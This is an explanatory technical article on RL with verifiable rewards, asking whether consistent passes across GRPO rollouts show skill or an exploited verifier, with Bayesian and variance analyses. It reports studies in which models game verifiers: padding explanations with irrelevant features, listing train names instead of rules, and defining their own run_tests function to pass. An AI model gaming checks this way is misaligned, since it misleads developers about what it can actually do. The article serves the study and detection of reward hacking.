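# Does consistent reward across samples show real skill or an exploited verifier?

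## Verifiers, repeated samples and two explanations of a high score

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. A verifier, usually a short program, scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert traces the name to Tülu 3, a 2024 training recipe. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were the first models to use the method successfully, and the rest of the industry soon adopted it for "reasoning" models, which write out their working at length before they answer.

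In both training and testing, developers usually have a model answer the same problem many times. When nearly every answer passes, the obvious explanation is that the model can do the task. A model can also get the same score by repeating a wrong answer that the verifier mistakenly accepts.

### The training loop

One turn of the loop starts with a prompt, which states the problem. The model responds to it several times, say eight, and the responses differ because the model chooses each word partly by chance. Each response, including its reasoning and any actions the model took, is a rollout, and the eight together are a group. The verifier scores every rollout, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The training algorithm then changes the model's parameters so that rollouts scoring above the group's average become more likely and those scoring below it less likely. Group relative policy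 optimization (GRPO) is the best-known algorithm of this kind. The loop moves on to other prompts and returns to the same ones later, sometimes hundreds of times.

Lambert gives two examples of a verifier. In the first, the prompt asks for the sum of all prime numbers less than 20. The model writes out its working and puts the final answer in a box, and a script extracts the boxed number and compares it with 77. Nothing else in the response affects the score. In the second, the prompt asks for a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number. The verifier runs the function on 0, 1 and 10 and gives a reward of 1 if it returns 0, 1 and 55. A function that returned 0 for 0, 1 for 1 and 55 for every larger input would also get the reward. For problems without a fixed answer or a test to run, developers often use a second language model as the verifier.

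Researchers disagree about how far to trust these checks. Lambert writes that most RLVR set-ups in mathematics and code need no learned model of quality, because models there are robust to over-optimization, meaning that pushing the score up does not make it a worse measure of real quality. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that answer checkers, test suites and judging models all make mistakes, and that training can build those mistakes into the model's behaviour.

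### A program that returns the middle element

In an invented example, a prompt asks for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The verifier runs three tests: [7] should give 7, [3, 1, 2] should give 2, and [9, 4, 7, 1, 4] should give 4. All three lists have an odd number of entries.

Suppose the model writes a Python function that returns `sorted(xs)[len(xs) // 2]`, the middle element of the sorted list. This is correct for lists of odd length. The median of an even-length list is the average of its two middle elements, but the function returns the larger of the two. For [1, 2, 3, 4] it returns 3, while the median is 2.5. It gets an even-length list right only when the two middle elements are equal.

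A group of eight rollouts scores 8 out of 8 if all of them contain this function. It gets the same score if all eight programs are correct, or if five are correct and three are wrong but pass the verifier.

Real models write programs like this. The *EvalPlus Poster*, from a project that adds tests to coding benchmarks, shows one by ChatGPT. The task was to return the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's program sorted them correctly, but its last line converted the list to a set and back, which can lose the order. HumanEval, a widely used benchmark of programming problems, counted the program as correct, even though it returned [8, 1, 6] when both lists were [6, 8, 1].

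The same thing happens during training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) used GRPO with groups of eight rollouts to train small models on MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks with about three tests each. Zhang points out that if the tests miss a bug, they miss it on every rollout, so the model is rewarded each time it writes that particular wrong program.

### Verifier reward and true reward

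The verifier reward is the score the verifier gives, and the true reward is the score a perfect judge of the intended task would give. The middle-element function has a verifier reward of 1, but its true reward is 0 if the task is to compute the median of any list. Developers may have to decide what the intended task is. Gupta and Joshi note that a developer who wants valid reasoning must also count a right answer reached through flawed steps as an error.

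A verifier can disagree with a perfect judge in two ways. A false negative is a correct response that the verifier rejects, as when the answer key has "1/2", the model writes "0.5" and the checker compares the two as text. An accepted error, or false positive, is a wrong response that the verifier passes. False negatives can do real damage in training, but they lower scores, so of the two, only accepted errors can explain a suspiciously high score.

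An exploit is a repeatable way for the model to produce accepted errors, such as returning the middle element. If a test server crashed and accidentally passed an incorrect program, that would be an accepted error but not an exploit, because the model could submit the same program again and fail.

Reward hacking occurs when verifier reward rises while true reward falls or stalls. Nobody can observe this directly in ordinary training, because nobody has the true reward. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a setting where they did have it. They wrote sets of access rules that allow or block an action depending on ten features of the situation, such as the user's role. There are only 124,416 possible situations, so a computer can work out exactly which features settle each decision. The model had to explain decisions by citing those features.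 One of the flawed verifiers rewarded an explanation if the cited features were enough to settle the decision, and didn't penalize irrelevant ones. The model trained on this verifier learned to add irrelevant features. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when three settled the decision. Verifier reward ended at 0.940, while true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667 on rules the model had not trained on. In ten further runs with other models and settings, training on this verifier always led to lower true reward than training on the true reward itself, though the size of the gap varied.

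Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, produced a much wider gap under more contrived conditions. Their model had to replace a sequence of digits according to rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint whose last two digits were correct and whose earlier digits were wrong. Before GRPO, the team trained the model on a mixture of examples that included wrong answers that the verifier accepted. After GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

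### Exploits without intent

The definitions of "exploit" and "hacking" don't require the model to know what it is doing, although both words suggest that it does. Moya and colleagues count any incorrect response that the verifier accepts as a hack, whatever led the model to it.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *confusion around the term reward hacking*, argues that the phrase has come to cover two different things. One is training that reinforces behaviour that a flawed reward scores highly but the developers did not want. The other, which the post calls task gaming, is a model cheating on a task it was given in plain words, for instance by tampering with the tests. The two often occur together, but each can occur alone. A reward that overvalues the word "genuinely" will teach a model to overuse it, which is not cheating, and a model can learn to cheat from documents about cheating, with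 no flawed reward involved. The post recommends keeping "reward hacking" for the training phenomenon, as the definition above does.

Zhang's experiment shows that an exploit can be just a common bug that weak tests miss. The wrong programs that earned reward looked like honest attempts, and a scan for known cheating patterns found none. On the task where errors were accepted most persistently, all 55 programs confirmed as wrong were different from one another, so variety among the rollouts would not have ruled out an exploit. On most of the tasks Zhang checked, the starting models already gave the same characteristic wrong outputs before RLVR began.

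### Three kinds of consistency

A model that "passes consistently" may be doing any of three things, and they do not carry the same weight.

A model may pass on repeated samples of one prompt. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this kind of consistency for AI agents by running each task several times, taking the success rate p, and computing (2p − 1)². The result is 0 when half the runs succeed and 1 when they all succeed or all fail, because the measure deliberately leaves out correctness. By this measure, consistency across samples means that the outcome repeats, so a bug that produces the same outcome every time also counts as consistent.

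A model may pass on many different tasks, which is harder to attribute to a single flaw in the verifier, since a function that returns the middle element of a list will fail the tests for Fibonacci numbers. But test suites for different tasks can share a flaw. If one script wrote all the test suites and generated only lists of odd length, similar mistakes would pass on every task where even length matters. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) defines universality as the fraction of prompts on which the verifier accepts the same wrong response. At a universality of 1, a model that always gives that response passes on every prompt, so it looks perfectly consistent across tasks as well as across samples.

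A model may also pass consistently on altered versions of one task, where the alteration should make no difference. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, used a puzzle in which the model reads descriptions of trains and has to write a rule that separates the eastbound ones from the westbound ones, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". Some models listed the eastbound trains by name instead. A verifier that checks only whether each train gets the right label accepts both the list and a real rule. Helff and colleagues then renamed the trains and checked the same output again, a test that a real rule still passes but a list of the old names fails.

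The reward record consists of the prompts, rollouts and scores from a training run. It always shows consistency across samples, because each group is a set of repeated samples for one task. It also has scores for many tasks, so anyone can compute consistency across tasks from it, within the limits of the tests that came with the collection. It normally has no data on altered versions of a task, because each task comes with one wording and one set of tests. Standard benchmarks also do not report how sensitive an agent is to changes in its input, as Rabanser and colleagues observe.

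### A working definition of skill

Skill here means success that persists under a better check and under changes to the task that are irrelevant to the ability in question.

Both conditions are needed because they catch different failures. If the prompt asked for the median of a list of house prices but kept the same three tests, the middle-element function would still pass. A better check that included an even-length list would expose the bug. In the prime-number problem, a model that had memorised "77" would satisfy any answer checker, because 77 is correct. Changing the limit from 20 to 30 would expose the memorisation, because the same method then gives 129.

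The definition is practical but imprecise, partly because a better check can still be wrong. Zhang re-scored the rewarded programs with about a hundred tests per task and audited all 2,821 of the main model's programs that failed. Only 47.57% were actually wrong. Most of the others failed because of faulty tests, inputs the task had ruled out, conventions the task never stated, or time limits. Skill also comes in degrees. A model that writes the middle-element function can sort a list and find its centre, but has missed one case.

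### Consequences for training and for benchmarks

During training, the update treats a correct response and an accepted error in the same group alike. How much harm this does is disputed. Li and colleagues describe two accounts in the literature. The first is that the model already made these errors before RLVR, and training leaves their share of accepted answers roughly unchanged. The second is that training amplifies them. Zhang's results favour the first account, at least for models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters trained for 400 steps. Training on the weak tests earned 8.37 points more reward than training on the strict ones, but the resulting models differed by only 0.20 points on tasks kept out of training. By contrast, the model in Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment got worse at its task while its reward approached the maximum. A developer who saw only the reward curve would have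 overestimated the model in both cases, and could not have told whether training had made it worse at its task.

A weak test suite credits some programs that do not work, which makes benchmark scores less reliable when people use them to decide which model is better or whether a class of problems is solved. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that expanded HumanEval's tests 80-fold and found that pass@k scores, which estimate the probability that at least one of k samples passes, fell by up to 28.9%.

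## How much evidence repeated passes give

Suppose all eight rollouts in a group pass. Once a developer has put numbers on a few assumptions, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the exact probability that the model can do the task. The most important assumption is how often a wrong method that has passed once will pass again.

### Eight passes out of eight

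The numbers in this example are invented. Before any results come in, the model is equally likely to have a sound method or a wrong one. A sound method always passes. A tenth of wrong methods are exploits that also always pass, like the middle-element function when every test list has an odd length. The rest pass only by luck, on 20% of rollouts, independently each time, as a model does when it guesses at random among five multiple-choice options.

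The starting probabilities are therefore 0.5 for a sound method, 0.05 for an exploit and 0.45 for luck. After n passes in a row, the probability of a sound method is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05 + 0.45 × 0.2^n).

After one pass this comes to 0.5/0.64, or 0.78. The table also shows the case with no exploits, where wrong methods can pass only by luck.

| Passes in a row | Probability of a sound method | Same probability without exploits |
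|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.908 | 0.998 |
| 8 | 0.909 | 0.999997 |

If exploits are impossible, eight passes are close to proof of a sound method, because each pass multiplies the odds in its favour by five, bringing them to 390,625 to 1. If exploits are possible, the probability of a sound method levels off at 0.5/0.55, or about 0.909. Eight passes all but rule out luck, but a sound method and an exploit both make every pass certain, so the odds between them stay at the initial 10 to 1 however many passes follow.

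The ceiling depends entirely on those starting odds. If one in a hundred wrong methods were an exploit, the ceiling would be 0.99. If the problem were hard and the model weak, so that a method started with a 0.1 chance of being sound, and one in ten wrong methods were an exploit, the ceiling would be 0.53.

Applying the average error rate to each pass independently can overstate the evidence. In the example, the verifier accepts 28% of rollouts from wrong methods overall. That figure gives the right answer for a single pass, but a developer who assumed that each of eight passes had an independent 28% chance of being a mistake would calculate odds of about 26,000 to 1, when the real odds are 10 to 1.

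Real checkers have flaws like this. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four mathematics checkers on answers constructed to be right or wrong. One treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.01%. It rejected every off-by-one answer when the correct answer was below 10,000, and accepted every one from 10,000 upwards. It accepted 16% of the 1,287 off-by-one answers it judged. If each rollout had an independent 16% chance of being accepted, eight acceptances in a row would happen about once in two million tries. But if the correct answer is 10,000 and a model always writes 10,001, the checker accepts all eight rollouts.

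Repeated passes can keep adding evidence if a false claim could still fail each new check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a person checking a language model's claim step by step. Each passed check multiplies an evidence value by 1/q, where q is an upper limit on the chance that the check passes a false claim. The person accepts the claim once the value reaches a set threshold. With q at 0.2, eight passed checks would give 390,625, the same odds as in the example without exploits. Eight rollouts on the same three median tests don't add evidence in this way. If the model always writes the middle-element function and has passed once, it is certain to pass again, so q is 1 and the next pass adds nothing.

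### When a sound method sometimes fails

The example assumed that a sound method always passes. If it passes 90% of the time and everything else stays the same, the probability that the method is sound rises to 0.87 after three passes, then falls to 0.81 after eight and 0.26 after thirty-two. It falls because a sound method now has only about a 3% chance of passing thirty-two times in a row, while an exploit always does.

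*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) models the same effect in police line-ups. In the model, a witness picks the suspect 52% of the time if the suspect is guilty and 13% of the time if innocent. A small share of line-ups are biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out, and in those 90% of witnesses pick the suspect regardless of guilt. If 1% of line-ups are biased and guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. If one line-up in ten thousand is biased, the probability of guilt peaks at five unanimous witnesses, and ten are weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule in ancient Jewish law that acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to condemn.

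The probability that every sample passes falls quickly with the number of samples only if sound methods fail fairly often. With a pass rate of 99.9%, the probability of eight passes out of eight is still 0.992, so a perfect group on an easy problem is not suspicious in itself.

A low pass rate is also evidence about whether the passes are correct. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) sorted mathematics problems by how many attempts a model needed to produce both a passing and a failing response. Human experts re-checked a sample of the passing responses and judged 28% to be false positives on problems that needed two attempts, 35% on those that needed three or four, and 49% on those that needed five to eight. Bayes' rule implies this pattern if a verifier accepts a roughly constant share of wrong answers, because accepted errors make up more of the passes as correct answers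 become rarer. Frequent passing is therefore some evidence of skill when errors are scattered. But every problem in this comparison had at least one failed response, so the experiment gives no error rate for groups where every response passes.

### Correlated errors and effective sample size

Nobody training a real model knows what share of its wrong methods are exploits. Researchers can measure a related quantity, how strongly a verifier's errors cluster within groups, usually with the intraclass correlation, ρ. They mark each rollout 1 if the verifier misjudged it and 0 if it didn't, then compare how much the marks vary between groups with how much they vary within groups. ρ is about 0 if errors fall on rollouts at random, and 1 if every group is either all errors or all correct verdicts. If the verifier misjudges 10% of all rollouts and ρ is 0.5, a rollout in the same group as a misjudged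 one has a 55% chance of being misjudged too.

Survey statisticians have a formula for how much information correlated observations contain. People who live on the same street tend to give similar answers, so interviewing eight of them is less informative than interviewing eight people from all over the country. The effective sample size is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the actual number of observations. An average over the n correlated observations is as noisy as an average over this many independent ones. If ρ is 0 the effective size is n, and if ρ is 1 it is 1, however large n gets. For any ρ above 0 it can never exceed 1/ρ.

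Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, applied this to mathematics rollouts. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, answered problems from three widely used collections eight times each, which gave 24,998 complete groups. The correlation was 0.530 (95% confidence interval 0.500 to 0.560), so eight rollouts counted as about 1.7 independent ones. At that correlation, sixty-four would count as 1.86, and no number would reach 1.9.

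Xin expected errors to cluster because eight answers to one problem usually have the same form. If a checker cannot read that form, it will probably misjudge all eight. The results by answer type fit this explanation. The last column of the table contains the formula's results for Xin's correlations.

| Type of answer | Groups | Correlation | Eight rollouts count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent or degree sign | 109 | −0.001 | 8 |
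| Number with a unit in words | 2,444 | −0.001 | 8 |
| Trailing spaces | 1,723 | 0.093 | 4.8 |
| Small number | 8,648 | 0.381 | 2.2 |
| Fraction | 3,826 | 0.469 | 1.9 |
| Other symbolic expression | 7,550 | 0.586 | 1.6 |
| Large number | 243 | 0.660 | 1.4 |
| Interval or tuple | 147 | 0.664 | 1.4 |
| Square root | 270 | 0.685 | 1.4 |

Errors over units, percent signs and trailing spaces hardly cluster, perhaps because a model adds them in only some rollouts. Errors on answers that a checker has to interpret mathematically cluster much more. Ranking error types by how much they cluster therefore nearly reverses their ranking by total failures caused. In Xin's earlier audit of checkers, spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures of one widely used checker. A tally of a checker's most common errors would mislead anyone worried about whole groups being misgraded together.

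Small samples can give misleading correlations. For large numbers, Xin found a correlation of 0.0 with 29 groups and 0.660 with 243, which is why the study reports only types with at least 100 groups. A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, had a higher overall correlation of 0.657, or an effective size of 1.43. This preliminary result comes from about 6,500 groups, has no confidence interval, and used a compressed version of the model, so the difference may not be due to model size.

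### What the correlation leaves open

Xin acknowledges that shared difficulty alone could produce some of this correlation. Suppose a verifier never errs on half of the problems and has a 50% chance of erring on each rollout of the other half, independently of the other rollouts. Its errors are independent within each problem, but pooled over all problems they have a correlation of 0.33, because they occur in only half of the groups. Breaking the results down by answer type removes part of this effect, but Xin did not separate the rest.

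A wrong answer that passes on the toss of a coin has only a 1 in 256 chance of passing eight times, so eight passes would still be strong evidence against it. An exploit passes all eight times. Both would raise the measured correlation, but only the exploit puts a ceiling on the evidence that repeated passes can give. For the same reason, the effective sample size can't be used in Bayes' rule as the number of independent passes. In the invented example, passes by wrong methods have a correlation of 0.286, which gives eight passes an effective sample size of 2.67. Using 2.67 passes at 28% each would give odds of about 30 to 1, three times too high.

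Xin's correlation of 0.530 probably describes mostly correct answers that are rejected together, because rule-based mathematics checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers. According to the studies that Gupta and Joshi surveyed, at least 99% of the answers these checkers accept are correct, but the checkers reject between 7% and 14% of correct answers on average. The correlation is therefore good evidence that verifier errors within a group are not independent, but much weaker evidence about how often wrong answers pass together. Xin also calculated it from rule-based verdicts against the answer key, without using the human labels that the study had collected, so it depends on how well those rules recognise an error.

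Test suites mostly err by accepting wrong programs, and many judging models also err by accepting wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report that on one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker wrongly rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model used as a verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers. Eight passes from a strict answer checker should therefore count as stronger evidence than eight from a judging model, even if the two had equal error rates overall.

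Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, did separate difficulty from other causes of correlation, though in a different setting. Nine language models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli used the majority label as the correct answer. By the same formula, the nine judges amounted to 2.18 independent votes, and adding more judges of the same kind could not raise that above about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. Difficulty, measured by disagreement among the human labellers, explained only 6.8% of the gap, or 13.5% with finer categories.

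All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them, whereas independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time. The 90.9% matches the ceiling in the invented example by coincidence, but the cause is similar, since agreement cannot rule out a shared mistake. Kohli used many judges on each item, while Xin used one verifier on many answers. Xin argues that extra verifiers would not fix the clustering, because it is a property of the group of answers. That seems too strong if the extra verifier fails on different kinds of answer, as a second checker that could read fractions would.

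### More samples and repeated checks

Developers also use verifiers to choose an answer, sampling until one passes. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) pointed out that this method has a ceiling too, because taking more samples makes it likelier that some answer passes but doesn't change the chance that a passing answer is wrong. On two programming benchmarks, they found that passing programs were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. Passing the same tests is therefore less evidence that a program is correct when a weaker model wrote it.

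Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for the ceiling. Let a be the chance that a sample is correct and accepted, and s the chance that it is accepted at all. If the developer draws N independent samples for a problem and submits a random one of those that pass, the chance of submitting a correct answer is

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The second factor approaches 1 as N grows, so the product approaches a ceiling of a/s. Suppose a model is right 30% of the time, and the verifier accepts all correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Then a is 0.30, s is 0.37, and the ceiling is 0.81, while eight samples already give 0.79.

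Running the verifier again on the same answer may not help either. A fixed test suite returns the same verdict on the same program every time, unless something random interferes. A judging model's verdicts can vary, so a developer might run it several times and take the majority. If each call has a 40% chance of accepting a particular wrong answer, a majority of five calls accepts it 32% of the time, and a majority of 101 calls about 2% of the time. But if each call has a 60% chance, those figures rise to 68% and about 98%. Iyengar proves that majority voting lowers the ceiling whenever it increases acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than acceptance of correct ones. In one set of mathematics results, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judging models.

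### What the training record cannot settle

Moya and colleagues prove that, without further information about which answers are correct, no monitor can be guaranteed to recognise an exploit from the records of a training run. This holds even if developers record not only the passes but also the text of every rollout, the probability the model gave it, and each change to the model's parameters.

Their argument uses what they call correctness assignments, each of which labels every possible response to every prompt as correct or incorrect. One assignment is true, but the training process uses only the verifier's scores, not the true assignment. An assignment is compatible with the verifier if it labels every rejected response incorrect. It may label accepted responses either way.

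Two programs for the median task both pass all three tests. Program A is the middle-element function, and program B averages the two middle elements when the length is even. Under one assignment B is correct and A is an accepted error, and the reverse is true under another. The second assignment makes sense for a different task, since Python's standard library has a separate function, `median_high`, that does what A does.

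Suppose we run the same training twice, once under each assignment, with the same starting model and random choices. The first prompt is the same in both runs, so the model gives the same response, the verifier gives it the same score, and the algorithm makes the same update. The two models are therefore still identical after the first step and, by the same reasoning, after every later step. The two records match completely, including every gradient and probability, although A is an error in one run and the right answer in the other.

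Proposition 4.1, the first of three results, concerns detecting whether the verifier has accepted any wrong responses. It compares an assignment under which every accepted response is correct with one under which some are wrong. The records are the same, so an alarm based only on the record goes off equally often in both cases, and its rate of catching accepted errors equals its rate of false alarms.

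Proposition 4.2 covers the case where the developer knows that the model produces accepted errors and must identify them. For any assignment that labels some accepted responses correct and others errors, there is an opposite assignment that swaps the labels, as with A and B. A monitor gives the same verdict on program A under both assignments, so it is wrong under one of them. If it guesses at random, its chance of error is at least one half under one of the two.

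Proposition 4.3 is about selective control, Moya and colleagues' term for adjusting training so that accepted errors become rarer but correct responses do not. Under the first assignment, this means making A rarer without making B rarer, and under the opposite assignment it means the reverse. No single adjustment does both, and the developer cannot tell from the record which one is needed. The proposition covers a common safeguard, a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The penalty limits how much the frequency of accepted errors can change, but doesn't determine whether it rises or falls.

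In terms of the Bayesian example, a sound method and a matching exploit make the whole record equally likely, so the record doesn't change the odds between them, and the 10 to 1 figure had to come from other information. The propositions also do not establish whether accepted errors become more common during training, which depends on the model and the verifier.

### Knowledge from outside the record

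The proofs assume a fixed verifier that accepts every correct response, and a monitor that has no other information about correctness. The limits still hold if the verifier rejects some correct responses. Moya and colleagues note that allowing these false negatives adds possible assignments and removes none, so the pairs that produce identical records remain.

Fixing the verifier matters more. If a developer adds [1, 2, 3, 4] to the tests halfway through training, program A will start to fail, and the record will then distinguish A from B. But the developer had to know the median of that list, so the new test adds information that the old record lacked. The same argument applies to any wrong programs that the enlarged test suite still accepts.

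The propositions matter in practice mostly when the monitor has no outside knowledge, and real monitors usually have some. The prompt, which is part of the record, contains the word "median". In the proofs that word has no meaning, so an assignment under which averaging the two middle elements is wrong counts as much as any other. Anyone who knows what a median is can dismiss that assignment, read program A, and see the mistake. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge of the task can exclude the assignments their proofs rely on, and that a monitor may do well on particular tasks. They rule out only a guarantee that holds for every compatible assignment.

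This also explains how a scan for cheating can work even though the propositions seem to rule it out. A program that flags code for reading the test file takes the record as its input, but its author already knew that honest solutions don't read that file. A language model that reviews the rollouts likewise uses what it learned about medians in its own training. Such knowledge can be wrong, and Kohli's results suggest that different models are often wrong about the same things. It also helps more on some tasks than on others. A reader can spot the error in a one-line median function in seconds, but may need hours to find the flaw in a long proof or a change to a large program.

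## What reward variance and group-relative advantages measure

Developers can calculate the variance of the rewards in each group and the advantage of each rollout from a training run's scores with almost no extra computation. They use the variance to judge whether the model is still learning, and the algorithm uses the advantages to update the model. Some monitoring tools also treat a sudden change in variance as a sign of reward hacking. With a pass/fail reward, both numbers depend only on which rollouts passed, regardless of whether those rollouts solved the task legitimately.

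### The variance of a pass/fail reward

Let p be the probability that a rollout passes on a given prompt. The reward r is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its mean is p. Squaring leaves 0 and 1 unchanged, so the mean of r² is also p. The variance is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean:

Var(r) = p − p² = p(1 − p).

The reward variance, p(1 − p), is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25, and falls to 0 at both ends. Suppose a model solves one task correctly on 98% of rollouts, passes a second on 98% of rollouts with an exploit, and passes a third on only 2%. The variance is 0.0196 for all three. The mean reward is lower for the third task, but the first two have the same mean as well as the same variance. This is because the pass rate p is the probability of a correct pass plus the probability of an accepted error, and the formula uses only the sum.

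*HPO* (2026) modifies GRPO, and one of its variants treats low reward variance as high confidence in the reward signal. When most rollouts in a group get the same reward, this variant shrinks the updates that would make the failing rollouts less likely. But a group with fifteen exploits and one honest failure has the same reward variance as a group with fifteen correct answers and one mistake.

### The advantage of a pass

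GRPO computes advantages in two ways. The simpler form subtracts the group's mean reward from each rollout's reward:

A = r − mean.

The usual form also divides by the group's standard deviation:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.

A variant called Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Implementations that do often add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.

Suppose k of the K rollouts in a group pass. The mean is k/K, so a pass lies (K − k)/K above it and a failure lies k/K below it. The squared distances add up to k(K − k)/K. Dividing by K − 1, as statisticians do when they estimate a variance from a sample, gives a variance of k(K − k)/(K(K − 1)). The advantage of a pass is its distance from the mean divided by the square root of that variance, which simplifies to

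√((K − 1)(K − k) / (Kk)).

The table contains the results for a group of sixteen.

| Passes among 16 | Advantage of each pass, no division | Advantage of each pass, with division | Total over all passes, with division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.68 | 6.71 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 7.75 |
| 12 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 6.71 |
| 15 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 3.75 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A single pass gets the most reinforcement when every other rollout in the group fails, but the total reinforcement across the group is largest when half of the rollouts pass. This is why Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* that GRPO learns most from prompts with a pass rate near 0.5.

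The formula contains only k and K, so the update treats correct answers and accepted errors in a group alike. If one rollout in sixteen finds an exploit and the rest fail, its advantage is 3.75. If fourteen of the others answer correctly instead, its advantage is 0.25. The update therefore reinforces a rare exploit more when fewer rollouts pass for any reason, and most strongly on problems the model can't yet solve.

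An exploit also changes the advantages of the other rollouts in its group. If four of sixteen rollouts are correct and the rest fail, each correct one has an advantage of 1.68. If four of the failures instead exploit the verifier and pass, the advantage of each correct rollout drops to 0.97. The remaining failures go from −0.56 to −0.97, although they are unchanged. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) describes this as a structural weakness of group-relative training, since one unsupported reward distorts the baseline for the whole group.

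Once all sixteen rollouts use the exploit, every advantage is zero, so training neither reinforces nor discourages the exploit on that prompt. The model can still change because updates on other prompts alter the same parameters. As Xin points out, any penalty for moving too far from the starting model also still applies.

### Exploit share by pass count

The number of passes in a group might still predict whether those passes are correct. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected direct evidence on this in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on LeetCode programming problems, with responses in groups of sixteen. A response could pass the verifier by defining its own `run_tests` function, and they counted it as an exploit if it did so but failed the problem's real tests. At the checkpoint where training began, 24.2% of responses were already exploits.

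At each step, a strong verifier ran the real tests on about a third of the passing rollouts. It checked whole groups at a time, either starting with those that had the fewest passes or in random order. Each method had three runs with different random seeds. Over the first five steps, exploits made up 62.5%, 55.4% and 56.5% of the checked passes when groups with the fewest passes came first, compared with 45.9%, 45.5% and 43.9% when the order was random.

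A pass was therefore more likely to be correct when more of its group had passed, the same direction Rao and colleagues found in mathematics. But the difference was modest. If the random groups were representative, a rough calculation suggests that about 39% of the passes outside the low-pass third were exploits.

Few passes in a group also stopped being a warning sign as this exploit spread. In runs where a caught exploit received the same reward as an ordinary failure, the share of all exploits found in groups with at least twelve passes rose from about half to over 80%. By then, the eight groups with the fewest passes held no more exploits than eight random groups.

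Problem difficulty probably explains much of the early pattern. Li, Wang and colleagues also sampled responses to 353 held-out problems and sorted the problems by how often the starting checkpoint solved them. The models trained with random checks defined their own tests in 98.6% of responses to the easiest third and 94.0% of responses to the hardest third. But only 1.9% of responses to the easiest third were exploits by the strict definition, compared with 31.8% for the hardest third. On easy problems the code usually passed the real tests anyway, so high agreement went with correctness even though the models were still defining their own tests.

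These results come from one exploit in one environment, at a checkpoint where the exploit was already common. They don't include the share of rollouts that used the exploit in groups where all sixteen passed. But they show that almost all rollouts in a group can pass with correct code while the model also tampers with the tests in nearly every one.

### Why zero-variance groups are common

If the rollouts for a prompt pass independently with probability p, the chance that all K of them get the same reward is

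p^K + (1 − p)^K.

For eight rollouts, the probability that all receive the same reward is 0.008 at a pass rate of 0.5, 0.43 at 0.9 and 0.92 at 0.99. Zero-variance groups therefore become common as a model masters its training problems, and they are also common on problems that are much too hard for it.

Xin found many more groups with zero reward variance than the average pass rate would imply. Qwen2.5-1.5B had a mean reward of 0.260 under a checker that compares answers as text after standardizing their formatting. If every prompt had that pass rate, about 9% of groups would have zero variance, but the observed rate was 64.8%.

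Mixed difficulty can produce this gap even with a perfect verifier, though verifier errors shared by whole groups could also contribute. If a model always solves 26% of the problems and never solves the other 74%, its average pass rate is 0.26, but every group has zero variance. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove the general result in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*. The formula above is a U-shaped curve in p, so by Jensen's inequality, its average over prompts with different pass rates is at least its value at the average pass rate.

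Their measurements show how large the effect can be. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B had an estimated pass rate of 0 on 57.5% of prompts from GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and 1 on another 22.5%. For groups of two, they calculated a zero-variance rate of 0.90, while applying the formula to the average pass rate gives 0.56. Xin therefore doesn't attribute the larger gap to verifier errors alone.

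The overall rate also combines groups that failed on every rollout with groups that passed on every rollout. In a logged run with groups of four, Nie and colleagues found that 69.25% of groups had zero variance: 54.75% had failed entirely and 14.50% had passed entirely. In Xin's data, the mean reward was 0.26, so at most 26% of groups can have passed on every rollout, and at least 39% of all groups failed on every rollout. Most of Xin's zero-variance groups were therefore failures, which can't contain exploits.

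### How trainers treat these groups

A zero-variance group takes as much compute to generate as any other but contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. Researchers have proposed several ways to avoid this waste. They usually treat a prompt as solved when every sample in its group passes, so each proposal also affects what happens when every sample passes by using an exploit.

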